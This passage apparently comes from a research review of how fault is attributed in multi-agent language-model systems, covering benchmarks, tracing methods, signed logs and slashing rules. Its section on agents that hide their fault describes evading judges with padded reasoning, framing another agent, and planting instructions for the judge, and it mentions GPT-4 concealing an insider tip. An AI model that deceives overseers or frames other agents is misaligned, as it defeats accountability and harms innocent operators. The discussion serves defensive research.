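Suppose B misreads $1,200 as $12,000 and A, by a separate mistake, sends the money to the wrong account. The job succeeds only if the supplier receives exactly $1,200. Correcting only B's figure sends $1,200 to the wrong account, and correcting only the account sends the supplier $12,000. If the run continues after a correction with no further fixes, as Liao and colleagues assume, there is no decisive error. If every later step becomes correct, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume, correcting B's figure also corrects A's account number, and B alone is at fault. The earliest inevitable step is still A's payment.

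A penalty system should hold both agents responsible here. If it cleared both because neither changed the outcome, each operator would avoid a penalty because the other was also careless. Two colluding agents could even add a redundant error on purpose so that both would be cleared.

#### An agent that did nothing

Suppose C never replies, and A pays after waiting ten minutes. The trace contains no step by C, so a definition of fault that selects one of the recorded steps can't select C's silence. A causal model can include a variable for whether C checked the figure. But a model with such a variable for every agent in the marketplace would also include all the others' failures to check it.

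Halpern illustrates this problem with the example of a hospital where none of the 100 doctors treats a patient called Billy, though one was assigned to him. The extended definition compares what happened with what normally happens. Doctors normally treat only their own patients, so only the assigned doctor's failure to treat Billy is a cause. Likewise, C's silence is a cause because checking was C's job.

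This makes causation depend partly on duty, and Halpern concedes that a modeller could rule out any cause by choosing what to treat as normal. Written terms limit that choice. Suppose the terms require C to reply within ten minutes, C doesn't, and A then pays. C has broken a duty. A has too if the terms forbid it to pay without a reply, but not if they let it pay after ten minutes of silence.

#### An honest agent that passes on false information

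Suppose an agent D converts the scanned invoice into text and adds a zero. B reads that text correctly and therefore reports the wrong amount. Under the sample vouch, S loses its stake even though B handled its input correctly.

Liao and colleagues separate the source of an error from the agents that carry it forward. They treat a later mistaken step as a carrier unless it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes a consequential decision. Under this rule, D is the source and B is a carrier, but A's decision to pay could count as consequential. Telling a source from a carrier requires a record of what each agent received, because a log of B's outputs would show that B told A $12,000 but not where B got the figure.

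Whether B deserves blame depends on what it should have known. Suppose the conversion adds a zero to one in a thousand invoices, and later agents accept whatever B sends. If B could see only the text, its degree of blame is 1/1,000. If B also had the scan, the client can argue that B should have compared the two. Chockler and Halpern give the similar example of a doctor who gives a patient a drug without checking for a well-documented danger. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually knew, but high given what the doctor should have known.

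#### A mistake in the instructions

Suppose the client tells A to pay the total on the last page. That total is $12,000, the client's total for the year, and the client has already paid most of it. B reads the figure correctly, C confirms it and A pays it. No agent made a mistake in carrying out the instruction, so there is no decisive error. Yet Zhang, Yin and colleagues required their experts to name one erroneous agent for every failure.

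One formula assigns fault to the earliest step at which failure is inevitable. If the agents can only follow the client's instruction, failure is inevitable from the start, so the formula selects step 1 and whichever agent took it, even though the real problem is the instruction. A causal model can miss this problem too. Only variables the model is built to explain can count as causes, so the instruction can't be a cause if the investigators treat it as background.

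Recording the instruction as a separate step authored by the client would fix this in both approaches. The penalty rules also need to allow a finding that no agent was at fault. Otherwise, S may have to argue about whether $12,000 was a "wrong amount" even though B copied exactly the figure the client asked for.

#### Harm when every agent kept its rules

Suppose agent A resends a payment request every minute until it gets a confirmation. Payment agent P treats every request as new and confirms it within five minutes. Both operators published these rules in advance. P's first confirmation arrives after four and a half minutes, by which time A has sent five requests, so the client pays $6,000 for a $1,200 invoice.

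Changing either agent's rule could have prevented the extra payments, so both rules are but-for causes, and a Shapley split would assign $2,400 to each agent. But neither agent broke a duty. Slashing them would penalise their operators for following their published rules, and cutting their trust scores would mislead clients, because each agent may work well with other partners.

The client is still short $4,800. There is a reasonable case for charging whoever connected A to P, since that party could have compared their rules before the first payment. That party is A's operator if A chose P, or the platform's owner if a platform matched them automatically. The platform's owner may also be deciding which agent was at fault.

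## How accurately fault can be traced to an agent

Even with an agreed definition of fault, someone has to read the trace to find the faulty agent. A trace can have more than a hundred steps, and the fee for a two-dollar job won't cover an expert's time. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read traces. In May 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues made this task measurable with Who&When, their collection of labelled failures.

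### The first measurements

The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 systems. The CaptainAgent algorithm built 126 of the systems, each a small team of agents for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs between them. For each log, they recorded which agent caused the failure, at which step, and why, and noted whether they were sure. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. It was difficult partly because, when an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the same sites to see whether the agent had missed the information or the information wasn't there.

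When the experts settle on a single answer through discussion, that answer doesn't show how often they would have agreed on their own. Two later projects measured independent agreement on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before their labellers conferred, Chen and colleagues got 0.72 for which agent was at fault and 0.64 for which step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for the step in traces averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 in programming traces averaging 120 steps. For about 8% of the programming traces, no two of the three labellers chose the same step.

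The labels have another weakness. Calling an error decisive is a claim about what would have happened if it had been corrected, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the Who&When experts judged this by inspecting logs, without correcting the step and running the job again.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways:

- It read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step.
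- It read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake.
- It decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remained.

Of the three methods, reading the whole log found the right agent most often (53.5% of the time), and reading one step at a time found the right step most often (14.2%). These figures are averages over logs with and without the correct answer to the original question. Averaged the same way, a random choice finds the agent 20.6% of the time and the step 11.6%, so the best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

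The gap between the two scores matters for penalties. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times in a trace. The agent's operator would then lose a stake based on a step where the agent didn't make the mistake.

The same methods did better across many failures than on any single one. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. This suggests that automated attribution is better suited to adjusting a trust score over hundreds of jobs than to deciding whether to slash an agent for one failure.

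### The best scores on the same logs

By 2026 the scores on Who&When were much higher. EMFA, the error-propagation method of Liao and colleagues, was not given the correct answers to the questions. It found the right agent in 74.1% of Magentic-One's failures and the right step in 32.8%. On the short logs, it found the right agent in 66.7% and the right step in 50.0%. Its average across the two kinds of log is roughly 70% for agents and 41% for steps.

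The differences between the leading methods are small. On Magentic-One's logs, EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points in finding the step amounts to two logs out of 58. EMFA also did best with GPT-4o, an old model, finding 50% of the steps in the short logs, compared with about 40% with three newer models. Liao and colleagues may have developed their prompts with GPT-4o, in which case the 50% would be partly a result of tuning.

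### What a fuller trace adds

A log of outputs from the invoice job would show that B reported $12,000, C approved it and A paid it. None of this is obviously wrong. The evidence against B is the invoice, which the log would omit because it was B's input. Who&When also records only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in it, a developer couldn't reliably identify the fault from those outputs alone.

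TraceElephant is a collection of 220 failures with much fuller records. It covers CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, a programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts it treats as separate components. Each trace includes the instructions and messages each agent received, the agent's tool logs, and a description of the system and its settings. The collection also comes with a working copy of the system, so an investigator can rerun a job from any point.

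Chen and colleagues measured what each part of the record adds by removing that part and retesting the same judge, a model that can look things up in the trace as it goes.

| What the judge sees | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system or its settings | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what the agents received | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

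Fuller traces improved accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%, and in identifying the responsible agent by 12 points, a relative gain of 22%. The scores aren't strictly comparable with those on Who&When, because Chen and colleagues place the fault at the point where failure becomes inevitable.

Even with full traces, the judge rarely found mistakes made early in a Magentic-One run. It located 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of a trace, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until something built on it fails, and by then the log contains many later errors that are easier to see.

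On an open network, operators may not share their agents' instructions and settings, so an investigator should expect results closer to those in the bottom row of the table.

### How the methods work

Most methods belong to one of four families. They differ mainly in how they narrow down a long trace before choosing a step.

#### Prompting a model as judge

The three original methods all use a judge that needs no training, only a prompt that defines the decisive error and asks for an agent and a step. The simplest improvement is to split the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o first name an agent from the whole log, then examine only that agent's steps. On Magentic-One's logs, this raised accuracy in identifying the step from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it used almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the log.

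Later methods develop the same idea. ECHO summarises the trace at several levels of detail and combines several analyses by voting. SDBL first identifies the part of the trace that probably contains the error, then searches only that part.

#### Training a model to trace faults

A fine-tuned tracer is a model trained on failures with known answers. AgenTracer is the usual example. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it starts from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and trains on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. Training uses a form of reinforcement learning that has the model write several answers about the same failure and makes the better ones more likely.

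Experts working at the Who&When team's pace would need more than a thousand hours to label that many failures. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how AgenTracer and similar projects produce labels automatically. They either replay a failed run with changes until it succeeds, or use a program to insert an error at a chosen place. In both cases the developers know where the error is without asking an expert.

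#### Replaying the run

Replay tests a suspicion by experiment. In the version Chen and colleagues tried, the judge reads the trace and lists the steps it suspects, then restarts the system from one of those points, changes what the agent did or received, and checks what happens. For the invoice, it would replace B's $12,000 with $1,200 and see whether A now paid the right amount. *Dittany* (2026) describes another system, DoVer, that tests its hypotheses the same way.

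Replay comes closest to meeting the definition of a decisive error, but its measured benefit is small. On TraceElephant, it raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent by less than one percentage point. Replay can rule out a wrong suspect, but it doesn't help if the judge never listed the right one. Language models also behave randomly, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

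#### Following an error through the trace

The agent that delivers the final result is often not the one that went wrong. *CoLFA* (2026) examined errors in steps where an agent made a decision. Agents other than the one that gave the final output made 65.3% of these errors in LongRCA, a collection of long traces, and 36.8% in Who&When's Magentic-One logs. Dependency methods therefore start by working out which steps relied on which.

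*DCFA* does this in five stages:

1. A model lists every step that looks wrong, however minor, with a reason.
2. It draws a link from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and if the earlier step was enough to bring it about.
3. Using these links and the correct answer, it picks a first suspect.
4. It imagines corrected versions of the suspect and of the steps linked to it, moving backwards to causes and forwards to effects.
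5. It chooses among the steps whose correction would most improve the outcome.

The improvement from correcting step i is

gain(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

where S(i) measures how close the outcome would come to the correct answer if the first i steps were right and the rest stayed as recorded. A model predicts that outcome, so nothing actually runs again.

In one of DCFA's examples, Magentic-One was asked about a missing character in a short program. Its web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented an answer from them at step 12. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because correcting that step helped most. If each agent had its own operator, the assistant's operator would pay the penalty rather than the web agent's, even though the problem began with the web agent.

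DCFA compares outcomes by how similar their wording is, which could work badly for payments because "A paid $12,000" and "A paid $1,200" are nearly the same sentence. A system that penalised agents over money would do better to compare the amounts.

EMFA also follows links between steps, but it starts from the visible failure:

1. It finds the step where the wrong result appeared.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which agent used whose information.
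3. It traces that information backwards from the failure, then reads forwards and marks where each error began, spread, changed or was corrected.
4. It separately looks for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
5. It takes up to two suspects from each search and asks a model whether a small repair at each would have prevented the failure.

Without its search for loops, EMFA's accuracy at identifying the faulty step in the short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. A loop, such as an agent repeating a failed search ten times, has no single bad output to trace.

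#### Scores on a common benchmark

Liao and colleagues compared methods from three of the families on Who&When. They also included CHIEF, which arranges the trace as a graph of causes at several levels and ranks the possible errors in it. GraphTracer is a fine-tuned tracer that uses a graph of how information moved between agents. None of the methods had access to the correct answers. Some scores come from the methods' original papers, so the conditions vary slightly.

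| Method | Family | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | Prompted judge | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| SDBL | Prompted judge | 63.5% | 39.7% | 68.5% | 27.8% |
| AgenTracer | Fine-tuned | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | Fine-tuned | 67.4% | 44.4% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
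| CHIEF | Dependency | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | Error propagation | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Most of the improvement came from searching the trace systematically. SDBL only narrows the search, without training or a graph, and it finds more than five times as many faulty steps in Magentic-One's logs as a single reading does. More elaborate methods add a few more points.

DCFA isn't in the table because it uses the correct answer. Across six models, it found 37% to 53% of the steps in the short logs and 16% to 24% in Magentic-One's. It took about 300 seconds per failure, compared with 15 seconds for a single reading. *DCFA* cautions against treating its results as automated judgments of accountability and recommends using them to help people analyse failures.

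### Why scores near 90% can mislead

Some published scores are far higher than these. Most come from failures that researchers created by planting an error. The largest such collection, Who&When Pro, holds 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's developers start from a successful run, introduce an error at one step, and keep the result only if the run now fails. This has an advantage over labelling failures by reading logs, because the correct label is known in advance and rests on an actual change in the outcome.

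*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracer that doesn't use a language model. The tracer represents each step by its words and short runs of letters. During training, it compares the faulty step with the other steps in the same trace and learns which features tend to distinguish them. It then scores every step in a new trace and picks the one with the highest score.

The tracer found the exact step in 90.9% of the text failures in Who&When Pro. Among failures that arose naturally, it found the step in 27.1% of those in TraceElephant and 37.5% of a set of 126 from Who&When. Part of the drop may be due to its training, which used thousands of planted failures but only a couple of hundred natural ones. Its accuracy also depended on having seen similar systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks it hadn't trained on, it found 49.0% of the planted errors,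 slightly fewer than a rule that always blames the last step.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a more serious problem. A step in a trace is usually wrong only in relation to something else, as B's $12,000 is wrong only because it differs from the invoice. Yet a simple program that examined the reasoning in each step separately found 95% of the planted errors in one system and 100% in another, because something in their wording distinguished them from the other steps.

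In the second system, the agent's reasoning also stopped at the planted error, because of how the developers had inserted it. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these traces, and both found nearly every error. When they then added ordinary reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points, but they had found fewer than 60% of the errors before the change. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

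Another of their tests compared planted and natural failures. A program that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The two groups also covered different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference, but the results suggest that a tracer trained on planted errors could do much worse on the real failures that lead to penalties.

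### Misbehaviour in simulated networks

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, reports a mean accuracy of 0.97 in identifying the agent responsible when 10% of agents are malicious. The system, called the Adaptive Accountability Framework, monitors agents while they work:

1. A tamper-evident ledger records their actions and messages.
2. Statistical tests watch for a lasting change that breaks a rule set in advance.
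3. The system links two events if earlier behaviour by one agent helps to predict later behaviour by another.
4. It estimates each agent's share of responsibility with an approximate Shapley value, using a sample of the possible groups.
5. It acts on the agents with the largest shares, for example by changing their rewards or limiting their connections.

The agents in these tests were simulated learners that chose actions to earn rewards. The tests included 87,480 runs of two tasks, and most runs had between 10 and 100 agents. The 0.97 does not carry over to language-model traces because they differ from these tests in several ways.

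The simulation defines in advance who is malicious and what counts as a violation. For example, a rule might require an inequality index to stay below 0.3, which a computer can check at every step. But no such formula can show that B misread an invoice, and in many jobs the parties would disagree about the right answer.

The framework also needs repeated behaviour, because it detects persistent patterns. The median delay before it detected a violation was 71 steps, and a quarter of cases took more than 177. The logs in Who&When average about 9 steps for the small teams and 52 for Magentic-One, so most jobs would end before a typical detection. B misread one invoice once, so there is no pattern to detect and no series of numbers from which to predict A's behaviour.

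The malicious agents have different goals from the others, whereas most failures in Who&When come from agents that were trying to do the job and made a mistake. Identifying a malicious agent among honest ones is easier than deciding which of several honest agents made the mistake that caused the failure.

A similar framework could still work where agents repeat the same simple action. A marketplace with thousands of invoices a day could track how often each invoice-reading agent's figures later needed correction, and notice when that rate changed. But good attribution wouldn't be enough by itself. In Alqithami's simulations, the share of compromised interactions fell by a median of only 11.9%.

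### When many agents may be at fault

Some failures could be the fault of many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents share a message board, some use it to plan a theft, and an investigator concludes from their messages that 600 took part.

Identifying which agents took part in a plan is a different task from finding a decisive error, because the investigator has to judge each agent separately and any number could be guilty. Messages are useful evidence, since an agent that offers to help leaves a record of its involvement. But the number found guilty depends on what the investigator counts as taking part, which may or may not include posting a file that others used, or reading the plan and staying silent.

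Such a case would have no verified answer to check against, so the figure of 600 would have no measured error rate. The nearest benchmark is Aegis, in which a judge must name every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of 600 conversations. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct sets, it scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%.

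The lenient measure would be a poor basis for penalties. If 600 of the 1,000 agents really took part, blaming all 1,000 would score 75% on it while wrongly accusing 400. In a system that slashes stakes, the number of innocent agents blamed matters at least as much as the number of guilty agents identified.

### Agents that hide their fault or frame another

The language-model benchmarks contain honest mistakes and planted errors, but no agents that try to mislead whoever reads the trace afterwards. That is reasonable for debugging, because a developer's own agents gain nothing from blaming one another. But an agent whose operator stands to lose a stake has a reason to make its fault look like another agent's. Language models have already concealed misconduct without a stake to protect, as GPT-4 did when it hid its use of an insider tip.

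Hiding a fault may not take much skill. Xu and Gao's added text wasn't meant to deceive anyone, yet one of the trained judges' scores fell by 99 points. B's operator could get a similar effect by having B write a few lines of plausible reasoning after every answer. If the tracer scores words, the operator could also test different phrasings in private and keep the ones that score as least suspicious. Untrained judges seem harder to fool this way. When Xu and Gao had another model reword the faulty step, the accuracy of the two judges they tested hardly changed. But the rewording kept the mistaken claim intact, and an agent hiding its fault would try to disguise that claim.

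It could be easy for agent B to frame agent C. Judges tend to look for the earliest uncorrected mistake, so B could send C an ambiguous request early in the job and later blame C's answer. B could also falsely write "C confirmed this figure against the original" in its report. A judge with C's records could catch the lie, but one that saw only the messages might believe it. B could even put an instruction to blame C in a message that the judge will read.

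Alqithami's threat model covers some of this. Malicious agents may know the detection thresholds and stay just below them, or collude to trigger false alarms, but they can't forge signatures. Signatures would stop B from inventing a message from C, but B could still sign a false account of its own work.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether an agent can mislead judges about who caused an error. Who&When Pro plants an error by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt. A second instruction could tell the agent to hide the error or make another agent look responsible. Running the same judges on both versions would show how often they switch from blaming the agent at fault to blaming an innocent one.

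## Proof, disputes and penalties on the wrong agent

A platform can sometimes establish which agent was at fault without a judge. If B signs one message giving the invoice total as $1,200 and another giving it as $12,000, anyone with both messages can see the conflict. But for a complaint that B gave poor advice, someone has to decide what good advice would have been. The table shows what it takes to settle different complaints about the invoice job.

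| Complaint | What settles it |
|---|---|
| B signed two final totals for the same invoice | Comparing the two messages |
| B's total isn't the sum of the lines it reported | Adding up the lines again |
| B reported $12,000 for a $1,200 invoice | Reading the invoice, if both sides accept that B received this version |
| C approved the figure without opening the invoice | A complete record of who opened the file |
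| B's summary of the payment terms was misleading | Somebody's judgement |

Only the first two can be proved from B's signed messages alone. Even for those, the rules have to specify which messages are final, because an agent that sends a second figure may just be correcting its first.

### Proving a fault from records

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) shows how much can be proved from records alone. The system is designed for networks whose computers belong to different organisations, which may be competitors and reluctant to share information. It guarantees that if a fault affects a correct computer, the system will eventually detect it and link it irrefutably to a faulty one. It also guarantees that a correct computer can always defend itself against a false accusation.

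Applied to agents, it would work like this:

1. Each agent logs every message it sends or receives. Each entry contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint.
2. An agent signs its latest fingerprint and attaches it to each message. The receiver sends back a signed receipt. Each side then has evidence of what the other's log must contain.
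3. Other participants, called witnesses, collect these signatures and inspect the agent's log. If two signed fingerprints can't belong to the same log, the agent has kept two versions.
4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the agent's program. If the outputs don't match the log, anyone can repeat the test and confirm the fault.

A fixed rule assigns the witnesses, so an agent can't pick its friends for the role. Witnesses can also check only a random sample of the logs, because the checking in *PeerReview* otherwise grows with the square of the network's size.

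The last step requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's output may vary, so a mismatch wouldn't prove misconduct. B's operator could fix the model's random choices and record its version, but a match would then prove only that B ran the promised program. If that program misreads this invoice every time, B would pass the test with the wrong figure.

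Disputes over missing messages are even harder to settle. Suppose A says it asked C to check the figure, but C says it received no request. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call these "he-said-she-said situations" in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*. In PeerReview, A can give the request to C's witnesses, who pass it on. If C still doesn't answer, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it responds. C's silence never proves a fault, because a broken connection would look the same. Other agents can reasonably stop working with C in the meantime, but slashing it would be premature.

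The guarantee also does not cover faults that no correct participant observes. For example, B's operator could agree to a bribe over the phone, and no log would contain it.

### Accountable safety

Proof-of-stake blockchains use the same kind of evidence to decide whom to slash. *Accountable Safety Implies Finality*, by Neu, Tas and Tse, defines accountable safety as the ability to show, after any inconsistency in the ledger, that a certain fraction of the validators broke the protocol.

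On Ethereum, validators vote on checkpoints, which are snapshots of the ledger at regular intervals called epochs. Each signed vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target. *Casper FFG with one message type and simpler fork choice rule* gives two slashing conditions for a pair of votes with target epochs e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> and source epochs s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>:

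- Double vote: e<sub>1</sub> = e<sub>2</sub>
- Surround vote: e<sub>1</sub> > e<sub>2</sub> > s<sub>2</sub> > s<sub>1</sub>

A validator that votes to link epoch 2 to epoch 7 and also epoch 3 to epoch 5 breaks the second rule, because the first vote surrounds the other.

These rules guarantee a minimum number of culprits if two conflicting checkpoints become final. A checkpoint becomes final with votes from two-thirds of the stake. If there are 100 validators with equal stakes, two conflicting final checkpoints need at least 67 supporters each, or 134 in total, so at least 34 validators must have supported both. Their signatures prove that they broke one of the two rules. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that conflicting final checkpoints would therefore burn at least a third of all staked Ether.

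Wrongful slashing is rare because an honest validator never signs two conflicting messages. Nobody can produce that evidence against it unless someone steals its key or its operator mistakenly runs the same key on two machines.

A validator can also stall the ledger by withholding its vote, without signing anything that proves misconduct. In a 2025 talk summarised by Solana Compass, the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden explained that slashing validators for stalling is much harder than slashing them for contradictions, and requires honest validators to control a majority of the stake.

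Even perfect proof can come too late. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) shows that slashing can't achieve its purpose against an attacker with a third of the resources if message delays have no limit known in advance. If they do, a suitable protocol can make attacks expensive as long as the attacker has less than two-thirds of the stake. Timing matters in vouching too, because evidence is of no use once the voucher has withdrawn its stake.

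Accountable safety can prove that a validator contradicted itself, but not that its vote was wrong. If B reports $12,000 every time anyone asks, its messages never conflict, so accountable safety provides no proof against it even if the figure is wrong.

### What a signed log establishes

B's signature on the message giving the figure as $12,000 proves that someone with B's key approved it. If A and C hold copies of B's later fingerprints, B can't change the entry afterwards without being detected. None of this proves that the figure was wrong, that a correct figure would have prevented the loss, or that A relied on it, since A may have taken the amount from a different message.

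A log can also be intact and incomplete. The fingerprints reveal a missing entry only if someone recorded it in the first place.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the toolkit that includes AgentMesh and Agent Hypervisor, describes how AgentMesh links each log entry to the previous one by its fingerprint. The entry format has no field for the agent's signature, and the collecting server computes the fingerprints, so whoever runs the server could rewrite an old entry and recalculate the fingerprints from there on. A copy of the latest fingerprint stored elsewhere would expose the change, but the public preview doesn't send one anywhere.

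The fingerprint also leaves out some fields. Microsoft warns that anyone with access could change an action's recorded approver, or the version of the policy that allowed it, without breaking the chain. In the invoice example, someone could replace C with another agent as the payment's approver, and the log would still pass verification.

Records can also be lost. By default, the toolkit holds up to 1,024 governance events while they wait for export, and drops the oldest when the queue is full. After five failed exports in a row, it stops trying for a minute. An agent in Agent Hypervisor's standard ring can make 20 requests a second, so if each produces one event, it could generate 1,200 events in that minute and displace the records of its earliest actions. The software counts the dropped events, so an investigator would know that records were missing but not what they contained. The audit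 collector also keeps entries for only 90 days by default.

### A dispute, step by step

When records don't settle the matter, the client needs a way to accuse B and B needs a way to answer. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Horus*, propose a procedure for agents that delegate work to strangers. For the invoice job, it would run as follows:

1. **Accusation.** B has locked up a stake and published its answer with supporting evidence. Within the challenge window, the client posts a deposit and states that the amount is wrong.
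2. **Evidence.** The judges receive the original task, B's answer and evidence, and the client's argument. Here that would include the invoice and B's signed reply.
3. **Verdict.** The network selects one or more judges, which Horus calls verifiers. Each first submits a sealed vote and reveals it later, so none can copy another. They rule for B or for the client.
4. **Appeal.** The verdict has its own challenge window. Anyone can stake money against it, and new judges then decide whether the first ones were right. If they weren't, the first judges lose some of their own stake.
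5. **End.** The process stops when a verdict survives its window without a challenge.

The two verdicts aren't enough for a job with several agents. B's figure may be wrong because another agent altered the invoice, so judges also need to be able to blame someone else or find the evidence insufficient. Horus doesn't involve vouchers, but a system that did would have to notify S at the start and let it submit evidence, since S could lose $2,000.

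Shi and Joo size the stake so that looking for errors is profitable:

stake > cost of proving an error ÷ probability that there is one

If checking an invoice costs $1 and B misreads 2% of them, a stake above $50 makes random checks worthwhile for a stranger who receives the whole stake. This condition leaves out what B gains by cheating, so it doesn't support Shi and Joo's conclusion that no rational agent would then cheat. A $51 stake would attract checkers but do almost nothing to deter an operator who stands to make $5,400 by cheating, even if the checkers caught the cheating every time.

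Appeals correct some mistakes, but they favour whoever can afford to continue. If the first round costs $10 and the price doubles each round, six rounds cost $630 in total. A client that has lost $10,800 may pay that, but one that has lost $50 will give up after two or three rounds.

Horus is meant only for tasks where someone can demonstrate an error, such as a misread invoice, at a reasonable cost. A misleading summary may not qualify, because a second panel could disagree with the first without either being clearly wrong.

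### TRUST and judges who lose money for disagreeing

Judges need a reason to look carefully, and one approach is to slash those who vote against the majority. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this penalty in auditing the reasoning of language models, and its April 2026 version extends the approach to groups of agents.

TRUST divides a record of reasoning into segments and sends each to several auditors, which can be programs, language models or people. They vote to pass or fail it by sealed ballot, and it passes with about two-thirds of the vote. Each human auditor has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a "correct" vote and a tenth of the way towards 0 after an "incorrect" one. An incorrect vote leads to a slash with probability

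p<sub>slash</sub> = p<sub>min</sub> + (p<sub>max</sub> − p<sub>min</sub>) × (1 − r)

An auditor with a perfect reputation therefore faces the minimum probability, and one with no reputation faces the maximum. If R is the reward for a correct vote, P is the size of a slash and ε is the auditor's error rate, an honest auditor expects to earn

(1 − ε) × R − ε × P × p<sub>slash</sub>

In the 2025 example, R is 6, P is 8, ε is 30% and the maximum slashing probability is 50%. An honest auditor with the worst reputation expects to gain 3.0 per segment, and a malicious one expects to lose 4.0. The minimum probability was 20%, but *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that this value fails one of the conditions for its guarantee and raised it to 35%.

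The weakness is in the word "correct", which here means that the vote agreed with the consensus. Suppose an auditor knows the right answer but thinks there is a probability x that the verdict will be wrong. If its own vote is unlikely to change the result, the advantage of voting honestly is

(1 − 2x) × (R + P × p<sub>slash</sub>)

This is positive only if x is below one half. Larger rewards and slashes don't help, because they increase the advantages of conforming and of honesty by the same factor. Sealed ballots stop auditors from copying each other's votes, but auditors can still guess how the others will vote.

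If most auditors run on B's model and repeat its error, an auditor that correctly reads $1,200 would risk being slashed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors and suggest using auditors from different model families. Their estimates of an honest auditor's chance of losing money over a day, which are below one in 10<sup>80</sup>, depend on errors being independent.

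Honest auditors can earn less for a correct vote than for a wrong one, even when errors are independent. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, five auditors judge a sound segment, 10% of auditors are malicious, the rest are wrong 30% of the time, and four votes are needed to pass it. Huang and colleagues say the segment passes 84.7% of the time, but their formula gives about 39%, because each auditor votes correctly with a probability of only 0.63. If a segment that misses the threshold counts as a fail and all stakes are equal, an auditor that correctly votes to pass the segment agrees with the verdict 53% of the time, compared with 84% for one that wrongly votes to fail it. With the payoffs above and a 50% slashing probability, the correct vote earns 1.3 on average and the wrong one 4.4.

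TRUST partly addresses this with test items whose answers are already known. An auditor can't do well on those by following a majority that is wrong. Scoring auditors mainly on hidden test items would reward accuracy more directly, but someone has to write the items, make them look like real disputes and decide the answers.

Cost is another limit. Huang and colleagues estimate $1 to $10 for each human check, so a panel of five costs $5 to $50.

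### How TRUST would divide the blame

The April version also has rules for turning judgements about each agent into a finding of fault. Auditors score every agent's output, and separately check whether each message arrived in the right format with its content intact. The system then classifies each agent after classifying the agents it relied on.

An agent with sound inputs and a bad output is a root cause. If its inputs came from an agent already found invalid, its bad output counts as an inherited failure. A reviewer that approved invalid work is "negligent" and can also be penalized. In the invoice job, B would be the root cause, and C would seem to be negligent.

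But the published procedure checks for negligence only if the reviewer's own output scores at least 0.8 out of 1. If auditors scored C below 0.8 because it had approved a wrong figure, the system would classify C's failure as inherited and excuse it, so a worse review could help C avoid the penalty.

The rule for messages has a similar flaw, because it marks the receiving agent as the root cause whenever an incoming message fails its format or content check. B could send C a garbled figure and get C blamed for it. Huang and colleagues call the procedure deterministic, which is true once the scores are assigned, but a mistaken score or a badly written rule will produce the same wrong result every time.

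### The penalty needed when innocent agents are slashed

Wrong findings weaken deterrence by narrowing the detection gap in Qazi's framework. If the system slashes B by an amount B<sub>s</sub> with probability q when B is guilty and f when it is innocent, the gap is q − f. To deter a gain of g, the penalty has to satisfy

(q − f) × B<sub>s</sub> ≥ g

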